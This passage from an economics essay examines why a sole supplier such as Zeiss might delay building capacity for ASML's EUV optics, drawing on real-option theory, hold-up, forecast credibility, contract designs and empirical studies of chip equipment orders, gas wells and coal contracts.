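Sometimes waiting isn't possible, because a supplier has to start by a certain date to have capacity ready for a certain year. It then has to pick a quantity and live with it. A newspaper seller has the same problem every morning, and the standard solution is known as the newsvendor rule. The best capacity is the one at which

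chance that demand does not exceed capacity = *s* / (*s* + *i*)

*s* is the cost of being one unit short, and *i* is the cost of one idle unit. The formula applies the earlier rule, *p* × *m* > *c*, to each added unit in turn, until the next would no longer pay.

In the earlier invented example, a unit of capacity costs 10 and earns the supplier 20 if demand comes. An idle unit costs the supplier 10, and a missing one costs it 10 in lost profit, so the ratio is 0.5. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 160 sets of optics, the supplier should build for 110. The supplier and its buyers together earn 50 from a unit they need, so a missing one costs them 40. For them, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the best capacity to 140. The supplier's choice leads to a shortage in half of all cases, compared with one in five at the capacity that is best for the whole chain.

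### When construction takes years

The models above assume that a firm can build instantly, or within a year. At Oberkochen, Zeiss took four years from groundbreaking to the first move-in. In a footnote to the 1986 paper, Pindyck expects such delays to magnify the effect of uncertainty, but Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, find that delays can cancel or even reverse that effect.

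Bar-Ilan and colleagues model an electric utility whose demand grows by 350 megawatts a year on average. Each kilowatt of unmet demand costs it $250 a year, and each idle kilowatt costs $100. If a power station takes one year to build, increasing uncertainty from a standard deviation of 10 megawatts to 450 makes the utility start its next one about a year later. If construction takes eight years, the same increase makes it start slightly earlier. A firm that can build instantly risks only having too much capacity, because it can end any shortage at once. When construction takes eight years, the firm also risks a long shortage, and the two risks roughly balance.

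An important difference between Zeiss and the utility is that Zeiss's buyers bear most of the cost of a shortage. In a simplified version of the model without discounting, uncertainty stops affecting the timing once construction takes longer than about 10 months. That cut-off rises to 1.7 years if a missing kilowatt costs the utility only as much as an idle one, and to 7.2 years if it costs a tenth of that. These figures depend on power-station costs and don't carry over to optics, but they suggest that a long construction time gives a supplier little reason to build sooner if it loses little from a shortage.

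The best-known argument against waiting, made by Bar-Ilan and Strange in 1996, is that with a long enough construction time, even moderate uncertainty could make a firm invest earlier than it would if it knew the future. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that they had confused the yearly volatility of the price with its spread over the whole construction period, a technical error that affected all their numerical results.

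In the corrected version, a firm with running costs of 1 a year invests at a price of 1.025 if there is no uncertainty. With 20 percent volatility, it waits for a price of 1.405 if construction is instant and 1.145 if construction takes six years. The delay removes about two thirds of the effect of uncertainty, but the firm still waits for a higher price than under certainty. More uncertainty can make it invest earlier over part of the range, but with a six-year delay the trigger price never falls below 1.025. Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014), in *Investment Lags*, solved the model by a different method and got results very close to Sødal's.

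The plant in this model is cheap, costing only as much as one year of production, and the firm can close it at no cost if the price is too low when construction ends. Sødal notes that a more expensive plant would need a longer delay to produce similar results. Results from other versions of the model are also mixed. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment if the delay is short. If the delay is long, a little uncertainty encourages investment and a lot discourages it. According to Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, the usual results, that longer delays and greater uncertainty both raise the threshold for investing, do not hold if the project is reversible enough or grows fast enough. Investment in EUV plant is hardly reversible, but the business has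 been growing fast.

Growth matters because a supplier should judge a plant by what it will be worth when it opens. In Delaney's (2022) *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, a firm that pays for the plant on completion multiplies the usual investment threshold by e^(−*μh*), where *μ* is the growth rate of the plant's value and *h* is the construction time in years. With 10 percent growth and four years of construction, the threshold falls by a third.

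That assumes the firm trusts its growth estimate. Delaney also considers an investor who is unsure of the odds and plans for the worst growth rate that seems possible. If the investor is unsure enough, the delay pushes the threshold above its usual level. Trumpf has had some reason for such doubt since its forecast of EUV orders for 2024/25 proved far too high.

A long construction time also reduces what a supplier can learn by waiting, because next year's orders may be a poor guide to demand when a plant opens in four years. Suppose that in the plant example, a year of waiting doesn't settle whether the boom will last, but moves the supplier's estimate of the chance to either 80 percent or 30 percent. The supplier builds only if the estimate rises to 80 percent. If there is a 60 percent chance of that, waiting is worth 19.6, compared with 32.7 when the year settles the question. If the estimate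 moves only to 70 or 45 percent, waiting is worth 13.1, hardly more than the 12 from building at once. A supplier that keeps waiting should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn.

### No rival to fear

Competition usually keeps firms from waiting too long, because a rival may take the market first. If the choice is now or never, the simple net-present-value rule applies again, and the supplier in the plant example would build at once, because 12 is better than nothing. McDonald and Siegel show that if a plant's value shrinks by 25 percent a year on average, as it might when competitors are expected to enter, the threshold for building drops from 2 times the cost to 1.04 times, with the same volatility and interest rate. A risk that the opportunity suddenly becomes worthless also lowers the threshold, acting like a higher interest rate.

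Their main case, however, is a monopolist protected from competitors, which describes Zeiss and Trumpf much better. In the plant example, if building now would keep a rival out for good and waiting would risk losing everything, the supplier would build now only if that risk were above 63 percent within the year. For two sole suppliers, the real risk must be close to zero.

For the same reason, ASML can't credibly tell Zeiss to build now or lose the business. Over time, repeated shortages might persuade ASML to develop a second supplier, or chipmakers to look for ways to use fewer EUV steps. Zeiss may take that risk into account, but either change would take many years, so the risk gives Zeiss little reason to build this year instead of next.

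### Building in stages

A supplier can usually build a plant in stages, which gives it one reason to wait. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* explains that the option to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the option to sell capacity later raises it. Zeiss can expand later but has nobody to sell EUV capacity to, so both facts favour a small first step.

The option to expand later is worth less if expansion becomes more expensive. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) studies firms whose chances to add capacity are limited because the cost changes over time or with the amount already installed. In the plant example, the cost would have to rise by 38 percent within a year to make waiting pointless. This could happen only in an extreme boom, if every supplier in the industry tried to hire the same builders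 and engineers at once.

The other effect favours an early start. A supplier can put up the building first and decide about the equipment later. Suppose the hall costs 15 of the 100 and takes a year to build, while the equipment costs 85 and goes in quickly once the supplier knows that the boom has lasted. The plant then opens on time in a boom, and the supplier loses only the 15 in a bust. The expected profit is

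−15 + 0.6 × (160 − 85 / 1.1) = 34.6

This beats both building everything now (12) and waiting (32.7). Starting the hall early is worthwhile if the hall costs less than about 19 of the 100. Buyers who wanted faster expansion could then offer a much smaller guarantee, since it would only have to cover an empty hall.

The calculation optimistically assumes that equipment arrives quickly. Zeiss's measuring machines for High-NA mirrors may take as long to make as the building that houses them. But the buildings do look cheap compared with the business they serve. For Trumpf, the yearly capital charge on an empty hall like its 2015 EUV project would be only about 1 percent of its EUV sales in 2024/25. The option value of waiting therefore better explains why suppliers delay ordering specialised equipment and hiring people to run it than why they delay putting up halls.

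## Theory: bargaining between one supplier and one customer

In the plant example, the supplier's earnings depended only on demand. A real supplier with a single customer also has to agree on a price with that customer, which may try to renegotiate the price once the plant is built. By then the supplier can no longer threaten not to build. A supplier that expects this may turn down a plant that would have made both firms richer, even when demand is certain and it has nothing to learn by waiting.

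### Hold-up

Suppose a plant costs 100 and makes optics from which the supplier and the buyer together earn 180, so building it would leave them 80 better off. They negotiate the price after the plant is finished. Neither can earn anything from the plant without the other, so they split the 180 equally. The supplier would get 90, which is 10 less than the plant costs, so it doesn't build. A promise by the buyer to pay 140 later wouldn't help if no court could enforce it, because once the plant exists the buyer does better by insisting on 90, which economists call hold-up.

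Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the problem with a printing press. A newspaper publisher pays the owner of the press $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 for the press. After installation, the owner could earn only $1,000 a day by moving the press elsewhere, but a second publisher would pay $3,500 to use it where it stands. The first publisher can cut its payment to almost $3,500 and still get its paper printed. Without the second publisher, it could pay as little as about $2,500. Oliver Williamson had earlier written about such opportunism between firms with few alternatives to each other, and Victor Goldberg had described a "hold up" problem in government regulation.

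Hold-up is worst when a plant has no other use. If the supplier in the plant example could sell the plant for 20, it would accept no less than that and split only the remaining 160 with the buyer. It would get 20 plus half of 160, or 100, and break even. A plant that makes EUV optics has almost no resale value.

The buyer can also change the decision by paying the supplier more than 10 towards the plant. The supplier must be able to keep the money even if the later price talks fail, because otherwise the payment is just an advance on the 90. The payment must also depend on construction. If the buyer simply handed over 50, the supplier would end up with 40 if it built the plant and 50 if it didn't. If the buyer instead pays the 50 in instalments as the plant goes up, the supplier has a reason to build, and each firm gains 40.

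Hold-up can also make a plant smaller instead of preventing it. In a model by Taylor and Plambeck (2007), in *Supply Chain Relationships and Contracts*, a supplier that will bargain over the price later builds the capacity at which

chance that demand does not exceed capacity = 1 − *c* / (*αr*)

Here *c* is the cost of a unit of capacity, *r* is what the two firms together earn from a unit they use, and *α* is the supplier's share of those earnings. The formula is the newsvendor rule, except that the supplier counts only its own share of the earnings. In the earlier example, *c* was 10, *r* was 50, and demand was equally likely to be anything from 60 to 160 sets of optics. A supplier that gets 40 percent of the earnings builds capacity for 110 sets. With 25 percent it builds for 80, and with less than 20 percent it builds nothing. The best capacity for the two firms together is 140, which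 the supplier builds only if it keeps all the earnings.

A buyer that bargains hard over the price therefore gets less capacity. *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts* (Cachon, 2003) shows that a buyer free to name the price would offer too little to get the capacity that is best for both companies, because to get one more unit of capacity it has to pay a higher price on every unit. In the example, such a buyer would offer about 15.6 per set used and get capacity for only 96 sets. The customer could thus be partly responsible for a shortage of optics.

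### Dependence on both sides

Zeiss is in a stronger position than the printer, because ASML can't buy its optical columns anywhere else. If the buyer in the plant example had another source that would earn it 120, the two firms would bargain over only the remaining 60, and the supplier would get 30 instead of 90. The buyer's dependence triples what the supplier gets, but 90 is only half of the joint earnings, and the supplier needs 56 percent to break even on the plant.

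Mutual dependence probably does more to protect a price the firms have already agreed on. A buyer that tries to break its contract risks slow deliveries, which could cost it far more than it would save. Klein and colleagues point out that the owner of a press can threaten a newspaper in the same way, because a newspaper can't wait a week to be printed. They suggest this is one reason newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally don't. If each side can hurt the other badly, both have reason to leave a signed contract alone. But a sudden change in the market can make one side much more dependent than it was when it signed.

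Klein and colleagues' best-known example is a 1919 contract between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made closed car bodies. Fisher needed special stamping machines, so General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. To keep Fisher from exploiting this, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, capped it at what other customers paid and provided for arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than expected. The markup had to cover Fisher's cost of capital, so as Fisher got more bodies out of its equipment, General Motors came to think the price was too high. Fisher also refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, which would have tied it more closely to one customer. General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists later disputed that Fisher had held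 up General Motors, so the case is weak evidence of how often hold-up happens, but it shows how hard it is to write a price formula that still suits both sides after a boom.

### Why forecasts alone do not persuade

A buyer usually knows more than its supplier about future demand. In the chip equipment industry, buyers commonly share a forecast before they place a binding order, and the supplier uses it as a soft order to guide production (Taylor and Plambeck). But in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, Lariviere and Cachon (2001) study a manufacturer that depends on one supplier for a critical component, and find that the manufacturer gains by inflating its forecast to get the supplier to build more. The supplier knows this, so it may ignore the forecast.

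The earlier example shows what the two firms lose. A unit of capacity costs the supplier 10 and, if demand comes, earns the supplier 20 and the buyer 30. The buyer knows whether the chance of demand is 80 percent or 10 percent. The supplier knows only that the two cases are equally likely, so it puts the chance at 45 percent, just below the 50 percent it needs to break even.

If the supplier believed a forecast of 80 percent, it would build. But a buyer that knows the chance is only 10 percent would give the same forecast, because the unit costs the buyer nothing and would earn it 3 on average. The supplier therefore learns nothing from the forecast and doesn't build. When the chance really is 80 percent, the two firms miss an expected gain of 30. The supplier also can't reliably detect exaggeration afterwards, because demand can be weak even if the buyer was honest.

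The buyer could promise to pay 4 if it does not need the unit. For a buyer with an 80 percent chance of needing it, the promise costs 0.8 on average and brings in 24. For a buyer with a 10 percent chance, it costs 3.6 and brings in 3. Only the buyer that expects strong demand would make this promise, so the supplier can believe it and build. The payment covers less than half the cost of an idle unit, and the promise persuades the supplier mainly by showing that the buyer expects strong demand. An unconditional fee of slightly more than 3 would also keep the other buyer from bluffing, but it would cost the honest buyer almost four times as much. Cachon also concludes, in a more general model, that the cheapest signals are those that cost the buyer money only if demand is weak, such as a firm commitment to buy a minimum quantity.

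Özer and Wei (2006) work out two contracts that make a buyer's forecast credible. In one, the buyer pays a fee to reserve capacity, and the supplier sets the fees so that the amount reserved reveals the buyer's forecast. In the other, the buyer places a firm order before the supplier secures capacity, which lets the buyer show that it expects high demand.

Owning part of the supplier also gives a buyer less reason to exaggerate, because it shares the loss on idle plant. In the example, the bluffing buyer gains 3 and the supplier loses 8. With a stake of 24.9 percent, the size of ASML's stake in Zeiss SMT's parent company, the buyer would bear about 2 of that loss and still gain about 1 by bluffing. With a stake above 37.5 percent, it would lose money by bluffing.

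These calculations assume that people lie whenever they profit from it, though in experiments they are often more honest than that. Even a costly commitment shows only that the buyer believes its forecast. If chipmakers sincerely expect too much from AI, they will sign commitments and the supplier will still end up with idle plant. The buyers' payments would then protect the supplier only if they were much larger than the 4 that made the forecast credible.

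### What each contract does

The earlier example also shows how contracts compare. In it, demand is between 60 and 160 sets, the capacity cost is 10, and the supplier and customer together earn 50 per set used. Profits are averages over all levels of demand.

| Terms | Capacity built | Buyer's profit | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays 20 per set used | 110 | 2,925 | 850 |
| Take-or-pay: buyer pays 17 each for 140 sets, used or not | 140 | 3,020 | 980 |
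| Reservation: buyer pays 7.5 each to reserve 140 sets, and 12.5 more per set used | 140 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Same reservation, but buyer can't check capacity | 80 | 1,875 | 1,225 |
| Same, with the 7.5 refunded for each set the supplier fails to deliver | 110 | 2,685 | 1,090 |

A take-or-pay contract protects the supplier against a slump, and here both firms gain from it. But the committed quantity has to be large to increase capacity. If the buyer kept the price at 20 and committed to only 100 sets, the supplier would still build for 110, since it would have built those 100 anyway. The commitment might get it to start sooner, because protection against a slump makes waiting less valuable. *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* describes a variant that ties the buyer's minimum order to its own forecast, so a buyer that forecasts more must also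 commit to buying more.

Cachon notes that firm commitments can be wasteful, because the supplier may make parts that nobody needs. They are also hardest to enforce in a deep slump, when they matter most. The buyer may then ask for relief, and a supplier with no other customer can hardly risk ruining it or fighting it in court for years. Collecting money through the courts is slow in any case. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts hadn't decided the lawsuits, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than the contracts entitled them to.

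**Capacity reservation.** Under the reservation contract in the table, the buyer still pays 20 in total for each set it uses, but 7.5 of that is due in advance, even for sets it turns out not to need. This change alone raises capacity from 110 to 140 and makes both firms better off, if the supplier builds what the buyer has reserved.

If the buyer can't check how much the supplier builds, the supplier does better by keeping the fees and building less. It collects the fees whatever it builds, so only the 12.5 per set used gives it a reason to build, and it stops at 80, which is less than it would build with no reservation. Refunding the fee for undelivered sets brings capacity back up to 110. To reach 140, the supplier would have to pay 37.5 for each missing set, which is the buyer's whole loss. Cachon reports that Erkoc and Wu, who studied similar reservation contracts, also found that large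 enough penalties make the supplier comply. But a maker of new and difficult optics might fall short without cheating, and it would want a higher price for taking that risk.

A buyer can easily see whether a hall exists, but has more trouble judging whether the supplier has enough trained people or how many usable mirrors its machines will produce. A reservation contract should therefore work better for buildings and equipment than for output.

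Companies that both design and make chips sometimes encourage contract manufacturers to add capacity by promising them a fixed share of whatever demand later appears. *Horizontal capacity coordination for risk management and flexibility* compares this promise with reservation fees. Such a promise would be worth nothing to Zeiss, which already gets all of ASML's orders for optical columns.

**Prepayment** helps a supplier that is short of cash or, like Trumpf, prefers to fund investment from its own earnings. It protects the supplier against a slump only if the supplier can keep the money when the orders don't come. If the supplier has to pay it back or deduct it from later bills, the prepayment is a loan, and the supplier still bears the loss on an idle plant. But a buyer that lets the supplier keep the money whatever happens takes on the risk that the supplier builds too little or fails.

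**Shared profit.** The supplier could also receive a fixed share of what the optics earn for both firms. This isn't enough by itself, because a supplier that gets 40 percent of the earnings but pays for the whole plant still builds for only 110 sets. It builds for 140 if it also pays only 40 percent of the cost and the buyer pays the rest. The two firms then have to agree on what the plant cost and what the optics earned, and either may be tempted to pad its costs. Such a contract also leaves out the chipmakers. Zeiss and ASML can share only what ASML earns, so if an extra machine is worth much more to a chipmaker than its price, they will still build too few unless the chipmakers offer to pay more or bear some of the risk.

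**Common ownership.** Klein and colleagues expect firms to merge when their assets are so specialised to each other that contracts become too costly to write and enforce. If ASML owned Zeiss SMT, it could order a new hall without negotiating over the price of mirrors. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, treat ownership as the right to decide everything that the contract leaves open. But when one firm buys that right, the other loses it, and the losing firm's managers become less productive. ASML should therefore buy control only if its own management would gain more from it than Zeiss's would lose, which is doubtful for a business that depends on decades of skill in making optics. A merger also wouldn't make demand steadier, so the merged company would have the same reasons to wait before building.

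### Promises between firms that keep dealing

Firms that expect to do business for many years can rely partly on informal promises. In the first plant example, suppose the buyer promises to pay 140 once the supplier has built the plant. If it then paid only 90, it would save 50, but the supplier would never trust it again, and the buyer would lose its gain of 40 on every later plant. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the buyer does better to keep its promise if a new plant comes up at least every six years or so. If it had promised only 110, breaking its word would save 20 and cost it 70 on each later plant, so it would do better to keep its promise even with almost 16 years between plants. A generous promise is therefore harder to believe than a modest one. Taylor and Plambeck (2007), in *Simple Relational Contracts to Motivate Capacity Investment*, likewise find that suppliers build little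 in response to a low promised price and don't believe a very high one.

In their main model, Taylor and Plambeck assume that after a broken promise the two firms go back to bargaining over each price. That assumption fits ASML and Zeiss, since neither could credibly threaten to stop trading. In the model, informal promises work better when the firms have poor alternatives to each other, because both then have more to lose. Such promises help most when the firms have similar bargaining power, capacity is neither very cheap nor very expensive, and the firms deal with each other often. ASML and Zeiss have no alternatives to each other and deal with each other constantly, but they decide on large new buildings only every few years.

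Demand that jumps between boom and bust makes informal promises less reliable. A supplier that has promised to build for a boom can save money by building only for normal years, and the buyer won't find out until the boom comes. In all of Taylor and Plambeck's simulations with smoother demand, a simple informal agreement came within 1 percent of the profit from the best possible one. With boom-and-bust demand, the simple agreement could be worthless at some capacity costs. In their model, the buyer can respond by sometimes ordering more than it needs, to test the supplier's capacity. With optics as expensive as Zeiss's, inspecting the plant would be much cheaper than placing extra orders.

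Promises are also less reliable when the relationship seems likely to end. If ASML believed the present expansion would be the last large one for decades, it would have less to lose by pressing Zeiss for a lower price afterwards. Zeiss might therefore want the most formal protection for the largest expansion.

### Would a sole supplier keep optics scarce on purpose?

A sole supplier may also expand slowly because the shortage is profitable. A monopolist can often earn more by selling less at a higher price, so the supplier might keep capacity short on purpose, even if it feared neither a slump nor its customer.

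Whether this works depends on how the two firms trade. Suppose the first set of optics is worth 200 to the buyer, each further set is worth 1 less than the one before, and each costs the supplier 40, including capacity. If the supplier sets a price per set and the buyer decides how many to take, the supplier's most profitable price is 120. It then sells 80 sets and earns 6,400, and the buyer earns 3,200. Together the two firms would earn the most at 160 sets, twice as many.

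A single large customer can instead offer to buy 160 sets for 14,400 in total, or 90 each. The supplier would earn 8,000 and the buyer 4,800, so both would be better off with more sets at a lower price. A monopolist with thousands of small customers restricts output because it can't make such a deal with each of them. Klein and colleagues similarly say that two successive monopolists could remove this distortion with a sufficiently detailed long-term contract.

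If the firms bargain only after the supplier has built, and split the value of the optics equally, the supplier builds capacity for 120 sets. This is still a shortage, but it results from hold-up rather than an attempt to raise the price. The supplier would build more if it could keep more of the value of the extra sets.

Deliberate scarcity is therefore most plausible if Zeiss and ASML trade at a single price per set and can't agree on volume discounts or payments towards plant. It is also possible if ASML profits from the shortage, because selling fewer machines might let it charge more for each one. ASML would then have no reason to press Zeiss to expand. ASML's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 and its search for ways to exceed them count against this, though it might still prefer a mild shortage to a glut.

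If ASML offered to pay for an entire new plant, the supplier's response would help show which explanation is right. A supplier that fears a slump or hold-up should accept, because it would no longer have money at risk. A supplier that profits from scarcity would refuse, or ask for much more than the cost of the plant to make up for the lower price on all its other sets.

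## Statistical studies and laboratory experiments on orders and capacity

Theory offers several good reasons for a supplier to hold back, but it can't show how much they influence real managers. The closest evidence comes from chip equipment orders between 1999 and 2001, which researchers used to study when suppliers start work on a machine that a customer has forecast but not yet bought. That is a smaller decision than whether to build a plant. Studies of other industries cover larger investments, and laboratory experiments test single motives. Some of this research finds that companies build too much capacity rather than too little.

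### When to start work on a soft order

*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) tracked a major chipmaker's orders with one large equipment supplier over 18 months from January 1999. The chipmaker posted soft orders with requested delivery dates on a shared online system and updated them every month. It cancelled 43 of the 143 soft orders and moved the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. The supplier usually needed three to five months to make a machine, but chipmakers wanted delivery within about three months, so the supplier often had to start work before it had a firm order.

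If the supplier starts early, it may spend money on a machine that the customer then cancels, or finish one that the customer doesn't want yet. If it starts late, it misses the date. The study writes the supplier's expected cost as

*p* × *c* × (months of work before a cancellation) + (1 − *p*) × [*h* × (months finished early) + *g* × (months finished late)]

where *p* is the chance of cancellation, and *c*, *h* and *g* are the monthly costs of cancellation, holding a finished machine and delay. Normally one would measure these costs and work out the best date to start. Cohen and colleagues went the other way. They assumed that the supplier had picked the dates that were best for it, and looked for the costs that would make those dates best. With the cost of delay set at 1, the cost of cancellation came out at 2.1 and the cost of holding at 3.0.

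Even if customers never cancelled, a supplier with these costs would start each machine so late that it missed the due date 75 percent of the time (3.0 / (3.0 + 1.0)). The risk of cancellation makes it start even later. The delays in the model were short, though, averaging about a third of a month.

The chipmaker lost far more from a late machine than the supplier did. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) cites an industry estimate that each hour's delay in installing a factory's capacity costs more than $100,000. The average machine in the paper's data cost about $1.4 million. If capital costs 15 percent a year, keeping such a machine in stock costs about $24 an hour. If one late machine holds up only a hundredth of the factory, the delay costs the chipmaker $1,000 an hour, and the two firms together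 would do best if about 2 percent of machines were late. These inputs are rough, but the gap between 2 percent and 75 percent leaves a lot of room for error.

So the supplier was probably too cautious to maximize joint profit. The study can't test whether the supplier was also too cautious to serve its own interests, because the method assumes that it wasn't.

The exact ratios are less reliable than the general picture. The supplier had not recorded when it started each machine, so Cohen and colleagues had to infer start dates from finishing dates, and they estimated 21 parameters from 100 delivered machines. A slow or overloaded supplier might also look like one that feared cancellations. Overload is unlikely to be the main cause, however, because production times differed by at most 0.7 months between half-years, against an average of 4.5 months, and managers told the researchers that this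 chipmaker, as the largest customer, always got priority.

The supplier lost little by delivering late because the chipmaker bought each type of machine from only one firm and couldn't punish lateness by switching. The two firms had detailed contracts, but the supplier could always blame a late delivery on missing parts or on the customer's own changes. Its main worry was that a poor record might lose it the contract for the next generation of machines, which Zeiss and Trumpf have even less reason to fear.

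Cohen and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate different terms. A late fee that doubled the supplier's cost of delay would shorten the average delay by 0.15 months, or four to five days. Halving the holding cost would shorten it by about 0.1 months, and halving the cancellation cost by only 0.03. Halving both would shorten it by 0.15 months, more than the two separate reductions combined, since a supplier protected against only one of these risks still holds back because of the other. For optics, this suggests that a promise not to cancel may achieve little if the customer can still postpone, so a take-or-pay contract would need to fix dates as well as quantities.

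The chipmaker could provide such protection by accepting machines early, paying part of the cost of cancelled orders, or using more standard components that the supplier could put into another customer's machine. A cancellation fee would also make the forecasts more believable. At the time, each of the chipmaker's factories submitted its own forecasts and could cancel at no charge, and a factory that exaggerated bore only part of the damage to the company's reputation. ASML now demands down payments large enough to hurt, which is close to what the study recommended.

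Caution can turn out to be right. In 1997 Boeing's suppliers apparently didn't believe its forecasts of strong growth, and a shortage of parts held up production of its 747 airliner. A year later, after the Asian financial crisis, Boeing was cutting 747 output. The equipment supplier's records also end before a downturn, the slump of 2001. But machines that it was slow to start in 1999 would still have been used, because the customer eventually bought 100 of the 143.

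### Suppliers and buyers who remember

Terwiesch and colleagues studied 3,031 orders placed between September 1999 and July 2001 by the world's most important purchaser of chipmaking equipment with 78 of its suppliers. The buyer shared forecasts, or soft orders, two years or more ahead but usually placed a firm order only three to six months before it wanted the machine. Only 53.2 percent of the soft orders became firm.

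Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can reward good behaviour and punish bad. The researchers looked for signs of this in the time from firm order to delivery, which would be shorter if the supplier had already started work on the soft order. They tested whether suppliers took longer when the buyer had often changed dates or cancelled orders in the previous three months, after allowing for the machine's price, technology and destination, the requested delivery time and the state of the market.

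For each month the buyer shifted an order's delivery date, the order took about a quarter of a month longer to arrive. If the buyer's recent date changes with a supplier had been a month larger on average, a new order also took 0.16 months longer, even if the buyer had never changed that order.

Cancellations had a larger effect, especially in an upturn, when a supplier has other customers to serve. The study's figures imply that raising the buyer's recent cancellation rate from zero to 45 percent lengthened the delay from about 20 days to 91 in an upturn, or 1.6 days per percentage point, but only from about 8 days to 14 in a downturn. A buyer that has cancelled orders therefore faces the largest added delay during a boom, when it most wants the machines.

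The researchers added up the months by which the buyer had moved an order forward or back, so changes in either direction counted against it. This may matter in 2026, because ASML raised its plans for 2028 within half a year. If suppliers treat any revision as a sign of an unreliable forecast, repeated upward revisions may persuade them less than a steady forecast would. But the study looked at changes in delivery dates, not quantities, and a supplier may well interpret a request for more machines differently from a request to have the same machine in June instead of March.

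Chipmakers were then moving from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, and the estimated odds that a buyer would cancel were about 70 percent higher for 300-millimetre machines, other things equal. For orders for development factories, which try out new processes, the odds of cancellation were about a quarter of the usual level. A supplier of High-NA optics might conclude that it can rely on the first few machines a chipmaker orders for development but should be wary of forecasts for volume production.

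In the study's model, the odds of cancellation were only 2 percent lower when the industry's new orders exceeded its shipments, so the slump alone doesn't explain the cancellations. Buyers may have placed many of the cancelled orders without ever fully expecting to need them.

The buyer also cancelled more often with suppliers that had delivered late in the previous six months. The effect was modest, as each extra unit of past lateness, apparently a month, raised the odds of cancellation by about a fifth, enough to take a cancellation rate of 47 percent to about 52 percent. Terwiesch and colleagues see this as the buyer punishing late suppliers with inflated forecasts. A simpler explanation is that when a chipmaker expects a supplier to be late, it orders more than it needs as insurance, or finds another way to make its chips and then drops the order.

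A similar objection applies to their account of the suppliers. A machine that is hard to build could cause both repeated date changes and a long wait, even if the supplier isn't punishing the buyer. The finding on the buyer's general record is more convincing because it concerns date changes on other orders, though the same pattern could appear if the supplier makes only machines that are hard to build.

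Zeiss and ASML are more evenly matched than the buyer and suppliers in the study. That buyer was powerful enough to insist on free cancellation, and its suppliers had other customers to turn to in a boom. Zeiss can't serve other customers ahead of ASML, but it can wait before buying more equipment.

Ren (2003), in *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, worked out that repeated dealing should be more likely to keep a buyer's forecasts honest if both firms value the relationship, exaggeration is fairly easy to detect, and the industry is stable. ASML and Zeiss clearly value their relationship, but their industry isn't stable. Zeiss can only partly detect exaggeration, since it can compare ASML's forecasts with later orders but can't tell whether a wrong forecast was dishonest or just unlucky.

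After these studies, the chipmaker began giving suppliers forecast ranges, such as five to ten machines this year, instead of single numbers. A range doesn't need revising whenever the outlook shifts a little. It also separates the machines the buyer is fairly sure to want from those it might want, which a supplier needs to know when deciding how much to build.

### Gas wells: waiting, but less than theory advises

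Data on drilling give a more direct test of the option value of waiting, because a well is an irreversible investment and its owner can often choose when to drill. Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017), in *Real Option Exercise*, studied shale gas in Oklahoma between 2005 and 2015. Each company already had one producing well on a site, which gave it the right to add more for as long as the first kept producing, typically 20 years or longer. A well cost $4.8 million on average, nearly all of it up front. By the end of the period, the companies had drilled more wells on 306 of the 819 sites and were still waiting on the other 513.

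As the theory predicts, gas producers drilled less when gas prices were more volatile. A one-standard-deviation rise in volatility cut the likelihood of drilling by 28.5 percent. Oil companies behave similarly, and weekly counts of American drilling rigs since 2012 have also fallen when the oil price became harder to predict.

But the gas companies drilled much sooner than they should have under the theory. They waited 22 months on average, although they could have waited 20 years. They typically drilled when a well was worth only about a quarter more than it cost. The expected profit was then $1.25 million, while the right to drill later was worth $2.60 million, so they gave up 52 percent of the option's value. Under other reasonable assumptions, the loss ranged from about 33 to 76 percent.

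If companies with excellent price data and little time pressure stop waiting so early, the option-theory rule of waiting until a plant is worth twice its cost probably overstates how long Zeiss would wait. But the 52 percent figure comes from a standard option model, and the companies may have known things about their wells that the model leaves out.

Competitors' drilling explains some of the haste. Each time a rival drilled on a neighbouring site, a company became about 30 percent more likely to drill on its own site. The company may have learned something about the rock from the rival's well, or its managers may have wanted to show investors that their prospects were equally good. In the version published in 2020, Décaire and colleagues conclude that peers' behaviour explains the timing of drilling as well as volatility does. Zeiss has no peer whose new factory could prompt it to build,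 so it may follow the theory more closely than gas drillers do.

### Coal contracts: commitments where partners are stuck with each other

Hold-up theory predicts that firms will seek protection before investing in something only one partner needs. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this on 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. Some power stations stand beside a mine and burn its coal, and neither would be worth much without the other, while other stations can buy from many mines. Joskow found strong evidence that the two sides sign longer contracts where such investments matter more.

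When contracts are compared, other features of those mines and power stations could explain the pattern. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act provided a better test. They reduced some utilities' dependence on particular mines, and those utilities moved to shorter contracts with fixed prices.

These results show that firms facing a risk of hold-up often manage to protect themselves with contracts. They don't show how many mines or power stations would have gone unbuilt without the contracts, or how many never got built because the two sides couldn't agree on one, because the records include only contracts that were signed. Long contracts are also much easier to write for coal than for optics. A ton of coal in year 15 is much like a ton in year 1, but the mirrors ASML will want in 15 years may not exist yet.

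### Shipowners who build too much

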